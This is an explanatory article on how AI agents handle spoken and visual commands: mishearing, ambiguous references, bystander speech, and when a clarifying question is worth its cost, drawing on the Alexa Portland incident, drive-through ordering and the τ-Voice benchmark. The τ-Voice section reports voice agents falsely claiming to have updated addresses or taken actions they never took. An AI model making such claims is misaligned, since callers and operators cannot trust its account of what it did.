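# Voice and image as input to AI agents: ambiguous commands, misreadings and clarifying questions

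## How spoken and visual commands reach an agent

An AI agent carries out actions for a user, such as placing an order, changing a booking or moving an object, while a plain chatbot only answers. People first gave agents written instructions, but increasingly they speak, point a phone camera at something, or share a screen and say "that one". Speech and pictures are less certain than typed text because microphones pick up traffic and other people, a photograph can show three things that fit one description, and speakers change their minds halfway through a sentence. When an agent misunderstands, somebody has to undo what it did, whereas a chatbot's misunderstanding only gives the user an odd reply.

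*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which a user asks a voice assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, but noise covers the number and the assistant hears "fifty". If the assistant places the order at once, the package goes to the wrong house. It can instead ask for the number again, which may prevent the mistake but requires another turn from the user. The better choice depends on what went wrong between the user's speech and the order form, and on whether the assistant had any sign of it.

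### From sound to tool call

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a structured instruction to another program that contains a function name and named arguments. The sample agent in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* has a weather function with one argument, the city. A delivery function might take a street and a house number. If the agent wrongly fills in 50 as the house number, the delivery program still receives a valid order and has nothing to check it against.

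The oldest way to turn speech into a tool call is a three-stage process that engineers call a cascaded system. A speech recogniser turns audio into text, a text model reads the text and chooses the tool call, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Developers can store the transcript, run checks on it and replace any stage, so OpenAI still recommends the design to people who want control over each step. However, the text model receives only the words. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists the loss of intonation and of overlap between speakers among the drawbacks, along with the delay that each stage adds.

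A cascade can also discard the recogniser's uncertainty. Some earlier dialogue systems passed on a "confusion network", which kept the alternatives for each word, so "fifteen" could be kept alongside "fifty". A plain transcript contains only "fifty", so the text model gets no indication that the word may be wrong.

Audio-native models take in sound directly. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a comparison of 28 such systems, counts a system as audio-native only if the model that picks the tool receives the audio itself. If that model reads only a transcript, the system is a cascade, whatever it is sold as. This definition affects how some recent products are classified. OpenAI's GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time and, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, decides several times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call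 a tool. It hands harder work to a separate model in the background. By OpenAI's figures, it scores 75.2% on a test of web search by agents, against 0.7% for the previous voice mode. But developers can attach an existing text workflow as the background part, and if that workflow chooses the tool from text, the agent is a cascade under the stricter definition.

Agents that receive raw audio can still mishear. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, omits one instruction from these agents' prompts on the ground that errors in an upstream recogniser are irrelevant to them. But the model can still take "fifteen" for "fifty", and without a transcript nobody can check at which stage the error happened. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that direct audio changes much by itself. One open speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like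 a cascade built on a matched text model. Another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently, and in background noise the cascades did better than the models that took in sound. The speech models retained information about how people spoke but failed to use it, which suggests that training is the bottleneck. Two open models are weak evidence about the commercial agents of late 2026.

### From picture to click

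Agents usually process images with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together. According to Google's documentation for its Computer Use model, the model receives the user's request and a screenshot, and returns a function call such as a click at a coordinate or text to type. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the developer's program runs the model's actions, captures the new screen and sends it back, until the model returns no more actions. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a click is a tool call like any other, with the function name "left_click" and a pair of pixel coordinates, 640 and 60 in the sample.

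Those pixel numbers are more exact than anything the user said. Suppose the screen shows two "Cancel" buttons, one for an order and one for a newsletter, and the user says "press Cancel". The call gives a single point and doesn't record that there was another possible button. A screen agent can still notice a mistake afterwards in the fresh screenshot, but batching actions makes this check less effective. Anthropic's model can return a click, some typing and a screenshot together, so if the click hits the wrong box, the text goes there too.

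An agent can also make a well-formed call without completing the task. Xu and colleagues distinguish between choosing a tool, running it, changing something in the outside service, and making the change the user wanted. An agent that reports "done" after only choosing a tool may be wrong about whether the rest happened.

### What can go wrong

Misrecognition occurs when the command was clear but the agent heard or saw something else. The usual score for speech recognition, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" has eight words, so one error gives 12.5%. The score is the same whether the recogniser gets "please" or "fifteen" wrong, but only the second error sends the package to the wrong address. Xu and colleagues point out that names, numbers and other values that end up in a tool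 call matter far more than the words around them.

Sometimes part of a spoken command never arrives. OpenAI's prompting guide for its realtime voice models gives the example of a caller who says "Check order three one" before the audio cuts out. The guide treats looking up order 31 as a bad response. Speech recognisers can hide a gap like this, though it ought to be easier to notice than a wrong word. Ivry and colleagues cite work in which clipped recordings produced transcripts with words that nobody had spoken.

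Referential ambiguity can occur even when the agent has heard every word correctly. For example, a person says "hand me the cup" when there are two cups on the table. Asking the person to repeat the command is useless, since they will say the same thing again. In underspecification, the command leaves out information the agent needs. "Send a package to Oak Street", for example, lacks a house number. The agent might find the number in an address book, but a better microphone would not help.

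A voice agent can also mistake another person's words for the user's. *Still Between Us* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) describes a user who asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion who cuts in with "No, let's just get the usual". A voice assistant may join the two into one utterance, as if the user had corrected herself. Lee and colleagues built 2,000 such synthetic interruptions and tested five existing models on them. The models were supposed to take relevant remarks from the second speaker into account and ignore irrelevant ones, which they did in 19% to 24% of cases.

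Training a model on interruptions alone raised its score from 24% to 82%, but the model then treated 86% of ambiguous recordings by a single speaker as interruptions. It had learned how interruptions are usually worded and made little use of the voices. Lee and colleagues then added ordinary one-speaker dialogue, plus copies of ambiguous transcripts spoken in one voice throughout, so that the model could tell the two situations apart only by sound. False alarms fell to 16%, and the main score held at 83%. On 100 more realistic recordings, taken from meetings, a sitcom and the researchers' own sessions, the trained model scored 60%, up from 17% before training. Telling the untrained model that several people were in the room raised its score from 24% to 37%, mostly because it began to ignore second utterances in general. A language model did the scoring, and the test covers written replies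 to speech, so it does not directly measure how often an agent would act wrongly.

Even a correctly identified speaker may have no authority to order the action, and voice recognition cannot settle that.

An agent that acts too early can place an order for fifty when the user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen". Xu and colleagues distinguish the moment when speech seems to have stopped from the "commitment boundary", the point at which a provisional reading becomes stored data, a plan or a request ready to run. Stopping the voice and cancelling the action are separate decisions, so an agent can stop talking when the user interrupts and still send the order it was preparing. Waiting, however, slows the response. Xu and colleagues cite a design that keeps speech and tool calls on one clock, which scored 85.56% with a delay of 0.648 seconds; a cascade scored 91.33% and took 2.77 seconds.

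### What an agent can do when it is unsure

An agent in doubt has more choices than acting or asking:

- It can act on the likeliest reading.
- It can look the answer up, in an address book, an earlier order or the conversation so far. OpenAI's guide still wants the agent to confirm an old value before using it.
- It can read the value back. OpenAI recommends doing this digit by digit for numbers, because reading out a full number can hide an error. "One, five" and "five, zero" are hard to confuse.
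- It can ask an open question ("Could you repeat that?") or a targeted one ("What is the street number?").
- It can list the readings it is considering. OpenAI's example is a caller whose number could be "119 or 1-19".
- It can decline, or pass the user to a person. If the speech was a television or a side conversation, the right move is to stay silent and keep listening.

OpenAI's guide bases the choice between acting and confirming mainly on the risk of the tool. An agent may run a harmless lookup as soon as the request is clear, but should confirm an exact identifier before using it, and the amount, target and consequence before making a payment. This makes sense because cascades lose information about how uncertain the input was. A rule to always read back house numbers works even when the agent doesn't know that it misheard. The guide also warns against telling an agent to confirm before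 doing anything, because this produces needless questions before harmless lookups. Asking when the command is already clear is over-asking, and it burdens users on every request that would have gone right anyway.

### When a question is worth its cost

The trade-off fits into a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the agent's current reading is wrong, C the cost of the wrong action, k the cost of putting a question to the user, and q the chance that the agent is still wrong after the answer. Then:

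- expected cost of acting = p × C
- expected cost of asking = k + q × C

Asking is better when (p − q) × C is greater than k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 10% chance of having the wrong house number on Oak Street. Asking a question adds a penalty of 1 and lowers the chance of error to 5%. If a wrong delivery has a penalty of 30, the average penalty is 3 for acting and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for asking, so the agent should ask. If the penalty for a wrong delivery is only 10, the averages are 1 for acting and 1.5 for asking, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The two options are equal when that penalty is 20.

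People tend to forget q, the chance that the agent mishears the reply to its question. If the user's kitchen is so loud that the agent mishears replies as often as requests, q equals p, the chance of mishearing the request, and asking isn't worthwhile at any stakes. The wording of the question also affects q. Noise can blur the answer to "Fifteen or fifty?" just as it blurred the request, whereas asking for the digits one at a time should lower q.

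An early statement of this reasoning dates from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message that the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, with a text classifier trained at first on about 1,000 messages. Horvitz gave a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, to each of four cases: the system acts or does not, and the user wanted the service or did not. With p now standing for the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

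p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formula for doing nothing has the same shape. The two are equal at a threshold probability, which works out as the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a missed one. If the unwanted action is three times as bad, the system should be more than 75% sure before it acts.

Horvitz then added a third option, asking. Asking is usually less annoying than acting when the user does not want the service, but usually worse than acting when the user does. That gives two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and opened the calendar above the upper one. Users could set both thresholds. Horvitz also argued for doing less when unsure. For example, if LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

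Horvitz addressed doubt about whether the user wanted help at all, which is simpler than choosing between two addresses. His formula also has no separate term for a misheard reply, although LookOut could take spoken answers, so a designer would have to include that risk in the utility of asking. The larger practical difficulty is estimating the probability, because an agent that sees only "fifty" in a transcript has no sound basis for a figure such as 10%. Later researchers have looked for ways to get usable numbers from a model. One is conformal prediction, which uses test cases to set how much doubt should trigger a question.

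### Scoring what happened

The final order alone doesn't show whether an agent handled uncertainty well. Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE, for task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects. The tester sets the goal and the forbidden actions, then runs the same agent on an original recording and on a damaged copy. In their worked example, the goal is one active order for 15 Oak Street. The damaged copy has silence in place of "fifteen", and the agent can't find the number in anything else available to it. It must get the number from the user and must not place a wrong order, even if it cancels that order later.

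| What happens | Recording | Goal reached | Violation | Recovery | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places the correct order | Original | Yes | No | No attempt | Yes |
| Agent asks, user answers, agent orders correctly | Number removed | Yes | No | Completed | Yes |
| Agent orders wrongly, user objects, agent cancels and reorders | Original | Yes | Yes | Completed | No |
| Agent asks, user refuses to go on | Number removed | No | No | Incomplete | No |
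| Agent guesses 15 and orders | Number removed | Yes | Yes | No attempt | No |

An agent reaches the goal when it achieves the requested result within the limits on time and turns. A violation is any forbidden action along the way. Task success requires reaching the goal without a violation. Recovery starts when the agent asks a question or the user objects, and it is complete only when the agent uses the new information to continue the task.

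The lucky guess in the last row gets the package to the right house, but it still counts as a failure because the number did not come from the user. That seems correct, because an agent that fills gaps with guesses will send other parcels to strangers, and a score based only on the final address would rate this run the same as the one where the agent asked. The cost rule also favors asking. If fifty house numbers were equally likely, a guess would be wrong 98% of the time, and with the invented figures above, asking would be the better choice once a wrong delivery cost a little more than 1.

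Ivry and colleagues then give hypothetical results for ten pairs of recordings to show the arithmetic. With the original audio, all ten conversations reach the goal and nine succeed. With the number removed, eight reach the goal, two contain a violation and six succeed, while the average number of extra user turns rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Recovery is complete in six of eight attempts, or 75%. With the original audio it is 100%, but that figure comes from a single conversation, in which the agent first sent an order to the wrong address. An agent that never asks and never gets corrected would have no recovery rate.

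The simulated user's replies in this example have no added noise. This keeps the comparison clean but also keeps q low, and Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can miss failures that occur when the answer is as hard to hear as the request.

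## Misheard speech at home and at the drive-through

News broke in May 2018 that an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, had recorded a couple's conversation in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to one of their contacts. According to Amazon, Alexa asked two questions before sending the recording and mistook background conversation for the answers to both.

### The Echo in Portland

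KIRO 7, the local television station that broke the story, interviewed the woman, who gave only her first name, Danielle. The family had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system. One of her husband's employees, 176 miles away in Seattle, received audio files from inside their house. He phoned and told them to unplug the devices because they were "being hacked". Her husband believed him only when the employee mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

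Amazon's explanation involved no hacker, only four mistakes in a row:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. Alexa took the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud "To whom?" and matched more background talk to a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa asked the couple to confirm the name, ending with "right?", and interpreted yet more background talk as "right".

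Danielle and her husband had given no command, whereas the user in the Oak Street example gave a clear command and noise garbled one word of it.

Danielle told KIRO 7 that the device did not audibly warn her before it sent the recording, whereas Amazon said that Alexa spoke twice. Both could be right if the questions came from an Echo in another room or one with the volume turned down, as a writer at the technology site Six Colors (2018) suspected. He had two Echos in a small apartment, both could hear him from almost anywhere, and the wrong one often answered. His explanation is a guess about the Portland case, but one would expect such a mix-up in a house with a device in every room.

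Amazon called the case extremely rare and said it was looking at ways to make such cases rarer. GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident* quotes the concern of two US senators, Jeff Flake and Christopher Coons, that the device "performed precisely how it was designed". Amazon's own account supports their concern, because Alexa recognized the speech poorly but followed the intended procedure, including the confirmation that should have caught the error.

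### Why the confirmation did so little

A confirmation protects the user because two mistakes are normally much rarer than one, but only if the mistakes have different causes.

Suppose that Alexa has already taken background talk for a request to send a message. In one such case out of ten, nobody can hear its questions and people keep talking, and their talk then passes for an answer to any given question 80% of the time. In the other nine cases somebody hears the question and stops the message. These numbers are invented. Over all ten cases, each question gets a false answer 8% of the time, and the chance that both questions do is:

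- if the two errors were independent: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%
- with the shared cause: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%

So the confirmation lowers the share of wrongly sent messages from 8% to 6.4%, while a designer who multiplied the two averages would have expected 0.64%. A third spoken question would lower it only to about 5.1%. If background talk has "answered" the first question, most likely nobody is listening, so the next question will probably fail too.

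Amazon stressed how unlikely the string of events was. But four mistakes in a row are much less unlikely than four separate accidents when they all come from the same cause, a smart speaker that nobody heard in a room where people were talking. Six Colors also pointed out that with so many devices and requests, even a one-in-a-million event will happen to somebody.

A better check would fail for different reasons than the first one. If Alexa had required a tap on a phone, the conversation about floors could not have confirmed the message. But a tap is inconvenient for people who use voice because their hands are full. A less demanding change is to require a spoken reply that seldom turns up in conversation, unlike "right". Alexa could also have dropped the message unless somebody clearly answered its question.

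### Automated ordering at McDonald's and Taco Bell

A drive-through customer at least means to talk to the machine, but the setting is difficult. Omilia, which supplies Taco Bell's voice system, lists problems such as road noise, regional accents, complicated changes to orders, and menus that vary by store and by day.

McDonald's began testing an automated order taker with IBM in 2021 and put it in more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by July 26, according to The Washington Times (2024). By then the system was known for its errors. Techlicious' *McDonald’s quietly tests AI drive-thru ordering at 5 Chicago locations* (2026) recalls a TikTok video from 2023 in which the system kept adding chicken nuggets to an order, even though the customers responded as a designer would hope, by noticing the mistake and immediately telling it to stop.

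Neither company said that the nuggets ended the trial. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* (2024) reported that McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy and that IBM called the technology "fast and accurate". According to CFO Dive, McDonald's came away confident that voice ordering had a future in its restaurants, and the tests were meant to find out whether automation saved money or time. The system could therefore have failed on cost or speed even with an acceptable error rate.

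In August 2025, a Taco Bell customer's attempt to order 18,000 cups of water went viral. Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* reports that the system glitched. Press coverage at the time said the chain was rethinking the technology, but the rollout continued. Omilia reported that the system was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states in July 2026. By November the count had passed 900, with more than 1,500 planned by the end of the year, according to Small (2026), in *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus*. Small also cites a sales increase of about 1.5% from bigger orders and a 6% rise in customer satisfaction. Omilia claims that complaints are no worse than at other Taco Bells. These figures come mostly from companies with a stake in the product, and the sales increase is weak evidence of accuracy because items added by mistake also make an order bigger.

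McDonald's is trying voice ordering again with an agent nicknamed Archy, part of a restaurant system called ArchIQ that it built with Google. In June 2026 Archy was taking orders at five restaurants around Chicago. A franchise owner in the trial claimed that Archy had handled over a million transactions, about 90% of them without human help, but McDonald's did not confirm this. By late September the company was planning a US rollout from 2027 and said Archy was more than 90% accurate. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* describes that accuracy figure as unaudited.

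The two 90% figures may not measure the same thing. Keefner (2026), in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru*, separates three questions that restaurants should ask: whether the system gets the words right, whether it turns them into an order the till accepts, and how many orders go through without an employee. A system can transcribe an unusual request correctly when the till has no entry for it. The chicken chain Bojangles added about 550 menu entries in the first month of its voice system to cover what customers asked for. That system reportedly handles over a million orders a week, with success rates around 98% by the companies' own figures, or about 20,000 failures per million orders.

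### What a limit, a person or a screen would catch

A plausibility check compares an order with what customers normally buy before it reaches the kitchen. A cap of fifty drinks would stop the order for 18,000 cups of water. Better speech recognition wouldn't help, because the customer was trying to order that many. The same kind of rule could stop a nugget order that keeps growing, but only after it had become unreasonably large.

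Such a rule misses ordinary mistakes. A regular cola instead of a diet one is a plausible order, and 50 Oak Street is a plausible delivery address. The Portland message would have passed too, since sending a message to a real contact is routine. A strict cap would also block a coach buying lunch for a team, so it makes more sense for a large number to trigger a question or a call to an employee than a refusal.

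An employee can understand "stop" and take the nuggets off the order, which the IBM system in the video could not do. But the employee needs a signal to step in. The agent could hand over the order when the customer asks for a person, when the customer has corrected the same item twice, or when the order exceeds a set limit. None of these conditions is met when the agent mishears "diet" and the customer doesn't notice.

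For the same reason, a fall in handovers is hard to interpret. At Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain whose voice system takes 1.1 million orders a month, orders that needed the crew fell by half between January and December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The system may well have improved, but an order with a mistake nobody notices at the speaker doesn't need the crew either, so the chain would also have to count wrong bags and refunds.

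Archy shows the finished order and the total on a screen before it asks the driver to pull ahead. This seems to me the most useful of the checks, because the driver can read the screen even if traffic noise made Archy hear "diet" as "regular", and only the driver knows what the order should be. This check fails if the driver doesn't read the screen. ArchIQ also verifies bags before they leave the window. If it compares the bag with the recorded order, it will catch a forgotten drink but not a misheard one.

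### Deciding whose words count

None of these checks deals with the first error in Portland, which was treating the couple's conversation as speech meant for Alexa. An agent can avoid that error in several ways.

The simplest cue that someone is addressing a device is a wake word. In a letter to Senator Coons, Amazon explained that the Echo keeps a short stretch of sound, constantly overwrites it, and looks for acoustic patterns that match the wake word, without transcribing anything. After a match, the device sends a recording to Amazon's servers, which work out what the customer wants. A match therefore shows only that somebody made a sound like "Alexa", not who spoke or whether the next sentence is a request.

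Addressee detection means judging whether a person is talking to the agent or to somebody else. The wording, timing and direction of the voice give some clues. A good detector would have stopped the Portland sequence at the second step, because a couple's conversation about their floors doesn't sound much like a dictated message. Benchmarks have begun to cover this. According to Ivry and colleagues' overview, WearVox, which tests assistants on wearable devices, checks whether an agent rejects side conversations. The customer-service benchmark τ-Voice includes coughs and side remarks.

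Speaker attribution, which means working out who said which words, would probably not have helped in Portland, where the voices belonged to the device's owners. It matters when a user gives a real command and somebody else joins in. At a drive-through, the system can't listen only to the driver, because children in the back seat may be ordering too.

Lee and colleagues, whose test of interruptions came up in the previous section, show that existing models are bad at telling a user from a bystander. They kept only recordings that a standard speech recogniser transcribed without error, so unclear words can't be the main explanation for the results. In one example, a user asks which company developed the Xbox, and a second person says "No, ask who made the PlayStation instead." The open model Kimi-Audio took the bystander's remark for the user's correction and answered that Sony developed the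 PlayStation. It gave the same answer when one voice spoke both sentences.

That was typical. Lee and colleagues compared each model's replies to one-voice and two-voice versions of the same words and scored how much wording the replies shared, with 1 meaning identical. Kimi-Audio scored 0.99 and OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model 0.93, so the change of speaker made almost no difference to what they wrote. But a low score doesn't prove that a model noticed the second voice, since Qwen3-Omni scored 0.39 and was the worst of the five at handling interruptions. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer voice systems may do better.

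Telling a model that several people were present helped only a little, even though the prompt also said whether to use or ignore the second speaker's remark. A deployed agent would have to work that out for itself. Training helped more. Training on ordinary one-speaker conversations lowered false alarms only from 86% to 67%, and most of the improvement came from interruption scripts spoken by a single voice.

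After recognising a second speaker, an assistant still has to decide what to do with the remark, and ignoring everyone but the user would be a mistake. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks for a reminder of Dad's birthday on August 10, and someone else says it is on the 12th. Under the researchers' policy, the assistant should use the correction. When they asked people whether they would be satisfied with how the trained model handled an interruption, about 66% of the judgments were favorable and 26% unfavorable. People differ about how much influence a bystander should have, so Lee and colleagues let users define their own policy.

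When an agent can act, the harm from obeying a bystander also depends on what the bystander asks for. Lee and colleagues warn that confusing speakers could lead to unauthorized payments or deleted data. In another of their examples, a user asks Qwen2.5-Omni to order a black leather chair, a second person says to compare other models first, and the assistant agrees to compare. This mistake is fairly harmless, since the user can repeat the order, whereas a bystander who says "make it two" could make the user pay for an extra chair. An agent could therefore let anyone pause an action but require the user's approval to start or enlarge one. Even under that rule, an interruption could leave the user without an answer, as happened when a bystander interrupted a question about a baseball team with "let me double check" and GPT-4o told the speaker to go ahead.

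## Customer-service calls under noise, accents and interruptions

Someone who phones a shop to change an order has to identify themselves, explain the change and approve it, often with traffic or a television in the background. A voice agent that takes the call must understand the caller and update the shop's records correctly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents complete such tasks. A GPT-5 agent working by text completed 85% of them. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the same tasks with clean audio, and 26% to 38% when callers had varied accents, spoke over background noise and tended to interrupt.

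### How a simulated call works

The 278 tasks come from an older benchmark for text agents: 114 for retail, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecom company. The tools and company rules are also the same, so text and voice scores are comparable.

GPT-4.1 simulates the caller. It writes each line, a speech synthesiser reads the line in one of seven voices, and software adds noise and phone-line distortion. The caller and agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond steps, so they can talk over each other. The voice services measure time by the audio they receive, so the simulation can pause between steps while GPT-4.1 generates the caller's next action, without adding a gap to the call.

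Clean calls use two American voices and have no interruptions, though the sound still goes through phone compression. Realistic calls use five other voices, four of them with strong accents from Bangladesh, China, Senegal and India. They also have indoor or street noise, a car horn or barking dog about once a minute, brief dropouts, coughs, and remarks to somebody else such as "hold on". Each call is scored pass or fail. A program compares the company's database at the end of the call with the correct final state, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the caller any required information.

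In one retail task, a caller named Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one available and to correct her address on her account and on two orders, which takes four changes to the database. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini Live, first looked up an email address she had never given. When it asked her to spell her name, it cut in after "Last name: P", then asked for the rest and found her account. She agreed to the exchange with "Yes, please", heard nothing for five seconds, and moved on to her address. The agent corrected the address on her account, falsely claimed to have corrected it on the orders, and never exchanged the puzzle. The call counts as a failure because the agent made only one of the four changes.

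### Text and voice scores

Each arrow in the table leads from the clean score to the realistic one.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 45% → 30% | 71% → 45% | 48% → 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28% → 30% | 48% → 40% | 46% → 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 20% → 18% | 28% → 21% | 58% → 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 31% → 26% | 49% → 35% | 51% → 38% |

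A good part of the gap between GPT-5's 85% by text and the 51% xAI's voice agent scored with clean audio would probably remain even if voice agents recognized every word. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and text gives it time to do so. GPT-4.1, which doesn't do this, scored 54%, only three points above xAI's agent. In telecom, xAI's agent beat GPT-4.1 even in realistic conditions.

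### What noise, accents and interruptions each cost

For the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time. "Turn-taking" covers interruptions, coughs, side remarks and a listener's "mm-hmm".

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
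| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but their effect varied widely between agents. They lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by just one, while Google's agent lost the most points from turn-taking. A company choosing by the clean scores would have picked OpenAI's agent, which also had the largest total drop.

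Small differences in this table mean little, because each figure comes from one run of 114 tasks and chance alone can easily move it by four or five points. xAI's agent scored 30% with accents alone but 39% with everything together, and Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensated. It's hard to see why traffic noise would help with an accent, and the nine-point difference could well be luck. The overall drop from clean to realistic conditions is more reliable, because Ray and colleagues ran both conditions twice and the drop was statistically significant for all three agents.

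### When to talk and what to ignore

| Realistic calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Responds or gives way when it should | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Interruptions per 100 caller turns | 21 | 14 | 84 |
| Ignores sounds it should ignore | 54% | 6% | 57% |

In Ray and colleagues' table, OpenAI's agent has the lowest rate of interruptions, although in one passage they say Google's does.

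OpenAI's agent has a good reaction time but very poor selectivity (the last row) because it stops talking at almost any sound. Reaction time is the average of the delay before the agent starts a reply and the delay before it stops talking when the caller cuts in. OpenAI's agent took 1.39 seconds to start a reply, longer than xAI's 1.15, but it stopped within 0.42 seconds. It ignored an "mm-hmm" only 2% of the time and a cough only 5% of the time. A caller who says "mm-hmm" while the agent reads back an order may therefore never hear the rest of the order.

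xAI's agent ignored 93% of the "mm-hmms", but it kept talking over callers, and did so 44 times per 100 turns even in clean calls. Interruptions are especially harmful when the caller is spelling, because the pauses between letters can pass for the end of a turn. Mei Patel got as far as "P".

All three agents had trouble with side remarks, which the caller makes to somebody else. Google's agent handled 45% of them correctly, xAI's 21% and OpenAI's 10%. The agents often took these remarks as meant for them. Alexa made a similar mistake in the Portland case, when it took a conversation about floors for an answer to its questions, although the agents in these tests had a real caller on the line.

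### Why calls failed

Two reviewers labelled the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. Forty-three of the calls involved tasks that two text models had solved but most voice agents failed even with clean audio. The other 48 involved tasks that most voice agents solved with clean audio but not in realistic conditions.

The agent was at fault in 77 calls and the simulated caller in 14. The agents' errors break down as follows:

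- 29 logical errors, such as changing the wrong item or forgetting half of a request
- 26 errors of hearing
- 12 inventions, including claims of actions that the agent never took
- 5 cases of silence
- 5 calls that ran past the ten-minute limit

Logical errors slightly outnumbered hearing errors, even though text models had solved all the tasks in the first group. The agents therefore lost some ability to follow a task when they had to do it in conversation. Mei Patel's call fits this pattern, because the agent eventually got her name right but failed afterwards.

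The false claims are perhaps the worst errors for callers. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call. An agent that mishears a house number may read the wrong number back, and the caller can correct it. But a caller who is told the change has been made has no reason to check until the parcel goes missing. Software around the model could catch this by comparing each claim of a completed change with the list of successful tool calls.

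Authentication, the step where the caller proves who they are, caused the most trouble in both groups. Until it succeeds, the agent can't do anything else the caller wants. The agents were instructed to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the lookup failed. They did ask, but still took the letters down wrong, so q, the chance of still being wrong after the answer in the first section's cost rule, was evidently high. τ-Elicit, a related benchmark, tests how well agents take down such details by voice.

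The review may somewhat overstate the role of authentication because it counted only the first serious error. Callers have to identify themselves at the start, so a failure there hides whatever would have gone wrong later. The 91 calls also come from two specially chosen groups of tasks, and the proportions may differ among other failures.

### How realistic the caller is

The 14 calls in which the simulated caller made the first serious error count against the agents, so the agents' scores are somewhat too low. Other researchers remove such calls. In *EVA-Bench*, automatic checks found caller errors in 12% of trials on four systems, and the software reran those conversations. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), another set of simulated calls, excludes 402 of 4,200 calls because of faults in the benchmark.

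Other simplifications make the calls easier than real ones. The simulated caller is more patient than most people, never forgets anything, and reads the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them. The tools respond instantly. The voices are synthetic and speak only English, whereas Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses recordings of real people. Ivry and colleagues warn that scores like these don't show how an agent would do with other tasks, sound conditions or kinds of conversation.

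Three of the four authors work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents and has an interest in how businesses judge such agents. The company has published the code, and outsiders have since run the test.

### Newer agents

According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice score rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% for an April 2026 model. The largest jump, 29 points, came when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts. Scores have since risen further. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the later public leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives results from separate runs.

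| Voice agent | Public leaderboard | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | – | 68.6% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 74.5% |
| Phonic 1 | – | 79.9% |

The best voice agents now score close to the 85% that GPT-5 reached by text, and the scores from early 2026 no longer reflect the agents a company can buy. Showing that the gap between text and voice has closed would require comparing GPT-6 Astra's voice score with its own text score.

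The two columns also differ considerably. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0's score of 52.1%, which *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* also reports, is 15 points below its score on the public leaderboard. That gap is larger than the entire drop from clean to realistic calls in the original tests. The Chinese edition of the second leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, calls the test τ-Voice 2.0 and notes that GPT-Live-1 ran with a different caller setting and extra instructions, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

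A single score is also a poor guide to whether an agent will handle the same request correctly each time. *EVA-Bench* includes five attempts at each of its 213 scenarios. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the standard for accuracy in 47% of all attempts and at least once in 71% of the scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts was 28%.

### Hearing or reasoning

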